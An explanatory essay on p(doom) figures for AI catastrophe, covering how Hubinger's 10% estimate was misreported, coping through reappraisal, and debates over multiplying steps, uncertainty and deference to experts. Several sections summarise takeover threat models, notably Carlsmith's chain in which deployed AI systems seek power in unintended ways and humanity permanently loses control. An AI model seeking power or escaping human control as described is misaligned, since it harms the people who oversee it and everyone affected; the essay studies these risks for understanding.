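# Revising one's estimate of AI catastrophe to cope with fear

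## What a doom estimate is and how people revise it to feel calmer

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Such a number is called a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These numbers frighten people, and some calm themselves by reconsidering their beliefs. They tell themselves that nobody can really know or that the experts disagree, or they stop holding a number at all. Psychologists have long studied this kind of coping, but nearly always with other fears.

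### How the 10% figure travelled

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Hubinger agreed and added the figure of more than 10%. In the same post, which CBS News quoted in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI smarter than any human). In a follow-up message, he called the risk from current models "low", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Two days after Coxon resigned, Fortune (2026) reported that his post had over 150 million views. Axios, in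 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, described an online panic.

Coxon had given a near date without a probability, and Hubinger had given a probability with a date around 2036. Within days, some writers had combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, did this and also attributed the estimate to Coxon, although the article itself credits Hubinger. The Irish Times reported a more than 10% chance that everyone would be dead by the next football World Cup, and attributed the forecast to an Anthropic "whistleblower". Even Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a newsletter essay challenging the figure, quoted Hubinger's post correctly but three paragraphs later described AI destroying us "by 2030". The writers probably confused the dates because "the next decade" and "the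 end of the decade" sound alike.

News coverage also dropped or changed other details. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, left "more than" out of the headline. A summary box on The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributed the estimate to Anthropic itself, a reading that Financial Express explicitly ruled out in *'AI could kill all humans'*. Briefly's *Shut It Down* described Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, as a former employee. One Indian headline, *AI could 'kill all humans' by 2036?*, gave the correct year.

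Getting the year wrong makes a large difference. If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% and the risk is the same every year, it works out to about 1% a year, and the chance of extinction before the start of 2030 is about 3.4%. Someone who believes "10% by 2030" holds a figure about three times as high, and the yearly risk it implies would add up to about 27% by 2036. Hubinger gave no yearly breakdown, and the risk may well be lower in the early years, since he worries about systems that do not exist yet.

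### What the number stands for

A p(doom) is a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes AI will cause a catastrophe. We can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by counting how often it rained on the days she gave that figure, but we can't check Hubinger's estimate this way because it is about something that has never happened and can happen only once.

Two people can also state the same number and believe quite different things. The podcast host Lex Fridman has put his p(doom) at about 10%. King (2024) noted in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years. If both men mean what they seem to mean, Hubinger is far more worried about the near future.

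One person can give two numbers as well. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, spoke on a podcast about the risk. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave his estimate as 50%. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, reported what was apparently the same conversation. Neither headline misquoted him. He had put the chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI at around even, and the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10–20%. The written breakdown that he published at about that time, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out as a diagram, is more exact:

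| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over, at whatever point | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within those ten years, by whatever route | 46% |

The outcomes overlap, so their percentages cannot be added together. The table also gives no calendar years. The ten years begin when somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so a person who expects that in 2060 can accept all three figures without fearing these outcomes in the 2030s.

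People also disagree about whether a world counts as doomed if humans survive in comfort but machines run it, so *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked its readers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas.) A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* imagined two party guests who each work out an average and announce "seven". They assume they agree, though they may have averaged completely different things, and they would have been better off knowing that they knew nothing about each other's calculations.

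### Four ways of talking the number down

Recalibration means reviewing the reasons for one's estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, then revising the estimate or how firmly one holds it. People who do this to feel better mostly rely on four thoughts, often several at once.

Shendruk gives the plainest example of the thought that nobody can know. She introduces her essay as something she thinks about every time fear of AI flares up, and says it "helps". She reminds herself that p(doom) is not a statistic. The odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of aviation records and the chance of rain from physics and long observation, while the 10% is, in her words, "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, draws a similar contrast with epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic, who had populations to study and earlier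 outbreaks to compare. In the extreme case, called deep uncertainty, the evidence does not settle even which model or probability to use. It is harder to say whether ignorance on that scale is any reason to think the danger is small.

Experts also disagree widely. The p(doom)s that Shendruk tabulates run from Sam Altman's "above 0%" to more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and she takes the spread as further proof that the numbers are meaningless. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, drew the same conclusion in a written passage that The Irish Times quoted, saying that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless". But in the same passage she judged that superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, are probably nearer the truth, and their estimates are low. Someone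 who concludes that nobody knows has no estimate to rely on, while someone who adopts the superforecasters' number because of who they are, without assessing the argument, is deferring to them. In deferring, she sets aside her independent impression, which is the estimate she would reach from the arguments alone before giving weight to what others think.

A third kind of doubt concerns the length of the argument. A story that ends in extinction needs many things to happen in turn, and the probabilities multiply. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole has a 33% chance. With ten such steps it has 11%. Some people dispute particular steps. Cantrill (2026), who builds computers for a living, argues in *The contagion of fear* that engineering requires action in the physical world, that robots cannot yet supply it, and that AI has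 only as much power over physical systems as people permit. The computer scientist Cal Newport disputes an earlier step in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He does not believe that agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, can become superintelligent on their own. A person can also distrust any long chain of hypotheticals on principle, which one commenter on LessWrong thought very reasonable. People argue about this move partly because multiplying the steps of one route understates the risk if several independent routes lead to the same end.

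The last move is to stop holding a single number. Gold asks the staff of AI companies to explain how things could go wrong without giving percentages, because a percentage makes listeners assume expertise and data that do not exist. King would drop the term p(doom) and have people name the specific event they mean. Gold still calls it obvious that AI poses serious risks, and King worries that the jargon makes those risks easier to dismiss. Even so, a frightened reader can borrow their advice and find "I don't know, and I'm not going to carry a figure around" easier to live with than "one in ten".

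Shendruk is unusual in saying that her argument comforts her. Newport wants his readers to be angry, and Cantrill expects his own argument to be "of little solace" to people already gripped by the fear. Cantrill illustrates this with a prank from his time as a first-year student, when he and some friends ran into a packed computer lab and shouted that a virus was spreading. People screamed and tore out cables, and many lost their work in the week before finals. Cantrill and his friends confessed immediately, but some of the victims did not believe them.

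### The psychological terms

Shendruk's reminder is an example of what psychologists call reappraisal, which means changing how one feels about a situation by changing how one interprets it. She now reads the 10% in Hubinger's post as a hunch, but neither the post nor what the AI companies are doing has changed.

Therapists use a structured procedure called decatastrophizing, which examines how likely a feared outcome is, how bad it would be and how the person would cope. Someone who dreads losing her job can get some relief from each part. Human extinction is hard to see as less bad, and nobody would be left to cope with it, so nearly all the relief has to come from judging it less likely. That may be why people frightened of AI put so much effort into their probability estimates.

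In disputing, also called cognitive restructuring, a person writes down a frightening thought, lists the evidence for and against it, and replaces it with a more defensible one. The thought might be Cantrill's version of the 10% figure, that a child born now may be killed by AI before middle school. The technique suits fears that the evidence contradicts. It is less clear what it should do when the evidence is thin and some well-informed people share the fear.

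Defusion means noticing a thought as a thought ("I am having the thought that AI will kill us") without arguing about whether it is true. Someone who does this can keep a credence of 10% or 50% and still carry on with their evening. Defusion is a useful comparison for the approaches above because any calm it brings comes without changing the estimate.

Reassurance seeking is repeatedly asking or checking whether a feared thing is safe, more for relief than for new information. Looking up what Hubinger wrote is ordinary fact-finding, but it becomes reassurance seeking when someone looks it up repeatedly in one evening or asks yet another friend whether the experts are exaggerating, even though each answer may be correct.

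Wishes can influence a judgement in two ways. Motivated reasoning is searching for and weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one prefers. One symptom is what King calls an isolated demand for rigour, in which critics who readily accept everyday probabilities insist on data when the subject is AI. Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions in general are "wishful". If she is right, this bias can affect the forecasts of people who build AI as well as the hopes of those who fear it.

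### Whether it calms and whether it is accurate

Whether this kind of revision makes the person calmer is a separate question from whether it gives her a more accurate view of the risk.

One reader might learn from the newspaper that there is a 10% chance of everyone dying by 2030, then look up Hubinger's post and find that the timeframe is actually "within the next decade". She now understands the claim better and feels calmer. Another reader might start from Maxwell's headline, look up the same post and find that 10% was only the lower bound. He also understands the claim better, but he has no reason to be calmer. A third might learn from Shendruk that the figure is a hunch and decide that the true chance must be zero. He may feel better, but Shendruk's argument doesn't support his conclusion, because there would be no data behind an estimate of zero either.

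It is hard to tell from events whether a revised estimate is more accurate. If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it, and one more year of survival does little to refute a forecast of 10% within ten years. The reasoning can still be checked, by asking whether a person has understood the claim, including its outcome and date, whether her estimate fits her other beliefs, and whether she would have accepted the same kind of evidence if it had pointed the other way. Someone who rejects Hubinger's 10% for lack of data, then quotes somebody else's 0.1% with relief, is applying different standards to the two numbers.

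## What uncertainty and long arguments do to a probability

People who complain that Hubinger's 10% has no data behind it have a strong case. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine the ways a forecaster might justify a probability of extinction to a sceptic and conclude that none of them works for AI.

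### Why the estimates are unreliable

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, and its estimate may vary by something like 20% depending on which drivers it treats as similar. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have looked for comparable records in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid end a civilisation either, but they can use theory to estimate the risk. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and calculate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests. No theory of that kind covers technical progress and government policy. Narayanan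 and Kapoor call the probabilities given for AI catastrophe "feelings dressed up as numbers", because a forecaster with neither records nor a theory has only her own judgement.

Someone might ask us to trust her estimate because she has been right about other things. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other never reports anything below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million danger a probability ten thousand times too high. To have a 95% chance of seeing the more accurate forecaster come out ahead, we would have to score on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. We therefore cannot tell from an excellent record on elections and wars whether someone's figure for extinction should have been 1% or one in a million.

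Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster's penalty is unlimited if she gives zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to report the top of her range. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive. They set these reasons aside because they are writing about public policy, where they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom because of a high estimate has to justify it.

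This argument concerns the burden of proof a government must meet before it passes a law, and has no bearing on what a frightened person should believe. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to private decision-makers using forecasts. A commenter on their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can hardly be confident in their later claim that restricting AI development would increase it.

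*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how societies assess risk, defends the use of rough numbers. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after NASA dismissed warnings from a contractor's engineers. Like those assessing AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. When people must choose, and doing nothing is one of the choices, contested estimates may be all they have. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, seems comfortable with rough numbers. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

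### What follows from not knowing

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of what he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy, the step from "nobody can know" to "so it will be fine". Cowen had written on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody foresaw what the printing press would bring, that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, and that extinction is one distant possibility among many. He concluded that we should go ahead with AI.

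Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, and that wouldn't reassure anyone. He then considers how ignorance could be a reason for calm. Perhaps things so rarely wipe out humanity that we need strong evidence before we expect it. But that depends on which past cases we count. Humanity has survived a hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of farming, which suggests a risk near zero. However, a more intelligent species has appeared among our ancestors about a dozen times, and by Alexander's count it wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. AI's safety record so far doesn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that a trend drawn from deaths caused by AI would probably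 give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, and people are worried about future ones.

Extinction doesn't have a 1% chance just because it is one of a hundred things that could happen. If it did, anyone could halve the danger from the starship by thinking up another hundred harmless reasons for its visit. A lack of proof doesn't make a claim false either. Alexander recalls that early in the COVID pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, before anyone had done a study.

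The starship example is a convincing reply to Cowen, but it doesn't support Alexander's own estimate of 33%. Ignorance alone doesn't justify a high estimate or a low one. Alexander also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, but that can't be right for every statement at once. AI might kill everyone, leave people alive but powerless, or do neither, and these three outcomes can't each have a 50% chance.

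In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) expresses ignorance as a range of probabilities. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six definitely has a star, so the probability of rolling one is at least about 17%. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so it could be as high as 67%. You might instead estimate a third, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but that single figure doesn't show how much the unseen sides could change the answer.

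Lohn then shows how two experts can give the same probability with very different amounts of evidence. One has evidence worth 25% for catastrophe and 75% against, with nothing left unknown. The other has 0.1% for and 0.3% against, with the remaining 99.6% unknown. The evidence is three to one against catastrophe in both cases, so both experts might say 25%. But the first has ruled out most of the ways things could go badly, while the second has ruled out almost nothing.

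This is roughly what happens to a person who decides, as Shendruk did, that 10% is only a hunch. Suppose she had been treating the figure like the risk of a car accident, with a solid 10% for catastrophe and a solid 90% against. If she now says that nobody can know, she replaces nearly all of both numbers with ignorance and no longer has an estimate. If she feels that her estimate has gone down, she is probably relying on an unstated belief, such as that dangers nobody can measure usually don't materialize. That belief may be reasonable, but she would need to defend it separately.

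Deep uncertainty, when even the choice of model is unsettled, pulls people's estimates away from both ends of the probability scale. "Nobody can know" is a good answer to someone who says that AI will almost certainly kill us, but not to someone who says that it might. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* traces many quarrels about AI to a related difference in conversational norms. Some speakers report how strongly they believe something, while their listeners think that no existing method could justify such a claim. (Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which people cannot attach probabilities.)

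### Multiplying the steps

Someone who distrusts long arguments does end up with an estimate, and usually a lower one. A story of catastrophe with six steps at 80% each has a chance of about 26%. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, worked through a real argument of this length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It runs roughly as follows, with every step happening by 2070:

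1. Developers can build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that make plans, outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, and understand what power would do for them.
2. They have strong incentives to build them.
3. They find it much harder to make systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to make systems that would, but that look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause enormous damage.
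5. This goes so far that humanity permanently loses power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what the future could be worth.

Carlsmith gave each of six steps a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%, an estimate he later raised. Six steps at about 61% each also give about 5%, so a person can think every step is more likely than not and still think it improbable that all six will happen.

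Yudkowsky thinks this method regularly misleads people, and calls the mistake the multiple stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his explanation at length. One problem is that the stages are usually connected. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and concluded that it was unlikely. But if Trump won the early stages, that would show Silver had misjudged him, and the later stages would become much more likely. People find it hard to revise their beliefs that far when they are only imagining the early wins.

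The effect can be large. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. Either AI is very hard to control, and each of six steps towards disaster has a 98% chance, or it is fairly easy to control, and each has a 62% chance. Taken alone, each step has an 80% chance, as before. But the chance of all six is 47%, because if the early steps hold, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the later steps more likely. Once five have held, the sixth is about 95% likely. Someone who multiplies six lots of 80% gets only 26%, because they haven't updated the chances of the later steps on the earlier ones.

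People also avoid extreme probabilities. They tend to give middling numbers for steps they know little about, and multiplying enough middling numbers makes anything look improbable. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, makes this complaint in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He points out that this pulls the answer towards 12.5% with three steps and 1.5% with six, which are the results of giving each step 50%. Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by rewriting his argument with only three steps, and it still came to about 5%. That is weaker support than it seems, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the versions. Soares gave the same three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes 77%, so the two disagree about AI itself as well as about multiplying the steps.

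A chain of steps also describes only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith says that his figure is a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe without all of his steps being true. Soares adds some probability for such cases, including systems that somebody releases by accident. A disjunctive argument is one in which any of several routes is enough, and its probability grows with each added route. Three unrelated routes with a 5% chance each add up to about 14%. Carlsmith replied that he did not think the routes he had left out accounted for anything close to half of the danger.

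Soares would rather people wrote out the case for survival in the same way. If survival requires six separate things to go right, and each has an 80% chance, then survival has a 26% chance and catastrophe has 74%. The percentages are the same as at the start, but the conclusion is the opposite because survival is now the outcome that requires every step. Carlsmith objected that survival probably doesn't require every item on such a list. For example, if AI turns out to be fairly easy to control, even a mediocre research effort might be enough.

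A recent exchange shows the appeal and weaknesses of multiplying probabilities. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and listed five ways humanity might escape. Perhaps nobody will build superintelligent agents (10%). If somebody does, ordinary training may make them safe (70%), and if it doesn't, better methods may (70%). Failing that, a near miss may frighten the world into shutting them down (60%), or they may be unable to defeat us (20%). The chance that all five fail is 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, objected that the list leaves out other disasters. One of these is people deliberately misusing AI, which Bentham's Bulldog himself puts at 8%, about three times his figure for the five-stage route.

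Harms also shows how the method can exaggerate a danger. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI that year. If she does the same for each of a hundred years, she ends up with a 63% chance of extinction, although each estimate seemed cautious.

Multiplying probabilities is not a mistake in itself. Kaufman had used it to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky called the result a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He added that online businesses do better when they estimate sales stage by stage than when they guess the total. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that multiplying is right for claims that do have many parts, such as a prediction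 that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you just after you win the lottery.

Bates makes a more technical version of the argument for lower numbers in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates accounts for uncertainty about each step's probability, arrives at a best estimate of 1.6%, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each of which is either certain or only 20% likely, with even odds between the two. In seven of the eight possible combinations the overall risk is 20% or less, and in four it is 4% or less. But the average over all eight is still 21.6%, the same as if each step had a 60% chance. A person who doesn't know which combination is the real one should use the average, even though the true risk may well be lower.

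A person convinced by one detailed story of extinction is often right to lower her estimate once she lists everything the story requires. It is less clear how much calmer this should make her. Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimate is 2.6%, calls himself a rosy optimist by the standards of people who have looked into the subject, but he also thinks his readers are much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

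### When the argument itself may be wrong

A more general way of discounting an argument comes from work on disasters that experts consider almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what we should believe when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the chance only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The probability we want is

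P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In words, we take the argument's figure and weight it by how far we trust the argument, then add what we would believe without it, weighted by how far we don't.

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not harsh on experts. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units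 and another expected metric ones.

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking at Oxford put the probability at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by at least forty zeros. The chance that somebody had made a mistake is far higher than that, so the exact number of zeros hardly matters.

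For an extremely low estimate, the correction almost always pushes the number up. But Ord and colleagues note that it works the same way in reverse and pulls extremely high estimates down. Here it is applied to an alarming argument about AI and to a reassuring one, with invented figures:

| | The argument's figure | Trust in the argument | Estimate without it | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
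| Alarming argument | 90% | 30% | 2% | about 28% |
| Reassuring argument | 1% | 90% | 20% | about 3% |

In the alarming case, 30% of 90% is 27 percentage points and 70% of 2% is 1.4, which gives a total of 28.4%. In the reassuring case, 90% of 1% is 0.9 points and 10% of 20% is 2, which gives 2.9%. The alarming estimate has fallen to less than a third of the original 90%, and the reassuring one has nearly tripled from 1%, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The corrected figure always lies between what the argument claims and what the person would believe without it.

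The estimate a person would hold without the argument therefore matters a great deal, and it is easy to choose one that suits us. If the person in the alarming case had started from 20% instead of 2%, she would have ended up at 41%. If the person in the reassuring case had started from 2%, he would have stayed at about 1%. Someone who wants to be fair should settle on this background figure first and use it for arguments on both sides, unless the way an argument fails is itself evidence about the danger. Distrust alone can't bring an estimate down to zero, because a person who stops trusting the alarming argument altogether is left with her background figure, and she needs a reason for that too.

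Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument reduces the uncertainty if it is independent of the first. Two experts who reach similar figures from different evidence should change her estimate more than ten who repeat the same reasoning.

### Refusing to act on an argument one cannot refute

Some people can't tell how an argument's steps are connected or how far to trust them, and know only that it sounds convincing. In "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", Alexander argued that such a person is often right to keep to ordinary beliefs and carry on as before, even if she can't find the flaw. When he was young, he read books of pseudohistory that convinced him completely. Then he read the rebuttals, which also convinced him, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that on such subjects, being convinced was very weak evidence that a claim was true.

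Cowen and Carlsmith both give reasons to apply this to stories about AI. In the passage that Alexander attacks, Cowen observes that destruction is easier to describe than the many small adjustments that hold a society together, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to become gloomier. Carlsmith has a similar unease about his own report. He suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered, and he notices that most of the people he talks to about AI risk already worry about it. Someone who has read a frightening essay can reasonably go to sleep, keep her job and go on saving for a pension without first refuting it.

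Someone who follows this rule will ignore sound arguments as readily as bad ones. That does little harm when the subject is pseudohistory, but it could do a great deal when the danger is new, because the warnings have to come as arguments before anybody has seen the damage. If everyone followed the rule, nobody would act on a correct warning. Even the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

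She also has to apply the rule to arguments she likes. If she can't judge the case for extinction, she probably can't judge Cantrill's case that AI will lack the robots to carry it out, and she shouldn't take comfort from his case merely because she can't see what is wrong with it. She can use the rule to decide how to behave, but not to estimate how likely catastrophe is. If a friend asks her for a number, she can say that she doesn't know, or give the number of somebody she trusts.

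## Borrowing an estimate from alarmed or unalarmed experts

A reader who sees Hubinger's 10% in a headline usually has no estimate of her own to compare it with. If she still believes the figure a week later, she is deferring to him because he works on the problem at Anthropic. She couldn't say why the right number is 10% rather than 2% or 40%.

*Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) explains that an independent impression can take account of other people's reasons, but not of the mere fact that they hold a view. If a newspaper reader works through Yudkowsky's arguments and finds them convincing, the estimate is her own, even though he supplied every step. If she adopts his 95% because he has thought about AI for longer than almost anyone, she is deferring. In practice it can be hard to tell which she is doing, because her view of AI depends on dozens of facts that she has taken on trust.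 EA Forum's *Independent impression*, a short history of the term, quotes the economist Robin Hanson asking whether something he had just looked up in an encyclopedia counted as his own impression.

Someone who borrows an estimate from experts can also keep her own. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should nearly always set aside the view they find most persuasive and adopt what an ideal consensus of experts would say. But Lewis wants them to remember their own view too. Someone might say that a claim looks 80% likely to her, but that she believes it at 60% because equally capable people doubt it. Lewis thinks the 80% is usually the more helpful figure to tell others, since they can combine it with other people's impressions without counting anybody twice.

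A borrowed estimate may not bring much relief. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, considers a person who accepts that most experts are probably right and she is wrong, but can't find the mistake in her reasoning. The paper calls her "inclined" towards her old view because it still seems right to her. A frightened person who adopts an expert's estimate of 2% could easily end up in the same position. She sincerely accepts the low number, but the argument for extinction still seems sound to her, so she may well stay frightened.

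### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

In 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay in which he treated extinction by AI as virtually certain. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, noticed that it caused a great stir despite having no substantial new arguments, and concluded that people were reacting to Yudkowsky's reputation. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has spent a long time on the subject. He wrote it partly because he thought a decent number of people were more frightened than they needed to be.

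Most of his evidence comes from Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010, and he expected people to misuse it. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement having a deep insight and writing a program that could improve itself. He thought the program would need little computing power. AI companies have since relied on huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better.

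By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's arguments at the time had important gaps and relied on a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, which many researchers have since come to doubt. As far as Garfinkel knows, Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky developed many of the original arguments and has probably thought about them more than anyone, which is a reason to give his views extra weight. Garfinkel had claimed that the poor forecasts cancel this out, but he later conceded that he had not properly supported that conclusion or shown how to weigh one against the other. He still holds that the record shows a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. When one critic compared the nanotechnology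 forecast to a silly high school essay, Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age decide a technology is about to kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made the main objection in the comments. He said that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that many cautious researchers have a clean one only because they have never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but he would correct for that and then still give him a good deal of weight. In Ngo's example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%. Ngo halves the 90% to allow for overconfidence and gives the result 30% of the weight:

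0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

He thought the gap between 10% and about 20% would rarely change a decision about which research to fund. He also thought we should look to people like Yudkowsky mainly for ideas worth taking seriously, and much less for exact probabilities.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that exact probabilities matter a lot to people who have to make decisions now. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing an engineered pandemic from killing everyone helps only in the one case in ten thousand where AI doesn't. If the chance is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value.

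A frightened reader is closer to Shah's position than to Ngo's, because she has borrowed a number, and the difference between 5% and 99% matters enormously to her. If Yudkowsky tends to overstate his confidence, she has good reason to discount his figure. But Garfinkel's essay mostly doesn't address Yudkowsky's arguments, and he notes that many other experts are also very worried.

### Switching to a calmer expert

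If she replaces Yudkowsky's 95% with Garfinkel's estimate, which in 2022 was in the low to middle single digits for this century, she will probably feel better and may be nearer the truth. But she is still deferring. In *Epistemic deference*, Rice says that a modest person tries to average the views of the people around her, while someone who defers can pick one person and ignore the rest.

She should therefore check the calm expert as carefully as she checked the alarming one. Garfinkel makes no claims for his own forecasting record, and he calls his estimate "still extremely high". Hanson's side of the 2008 debate has held up better on computing power, but Garfinkel notes that Hanson had also praised Cyc, an attempt to write common sense into a computer by hand that now looks like a dead end. If she looked up Yudkowsky's failed forecasts but nobody else's, she has chosen her new expert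 mainly because she prefers his estimate.

### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers have studied a simpler case, in which two equally capable and well-informed people reach different conclusions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. Two of them, who are equally good at arithmetic, work out each person's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and neither seems especially tired or drunk. Each should surely become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

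According to what the philosopher Thomas Kelly calls the equal weight view, you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. If two friends put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and 70%, the view says both should move to 50%. People who hold this view usually add that any reason for discounting the other person has to be independent of the disagreement. You can discount a friend's estimate of 4% if you know he only skimmed the reading, but you can't infer that he skimmed it from the estimate itself. Similarly, a calm person can't dismiss a friend as hysterical just for being worried.

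Other philosophers think you may hold firm if the arguments really favour your side. Kelly imagines two people whose evidence supports a probability of 30%. Both misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%, then settle on 80% when they meet. He finds it hard to believe that 80% is reasonable, since it is still far from what the evidence supports. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a colleague who denies that two and two make four. That should make you worry about your colleague, but it shouldn't make you doubt that they do.

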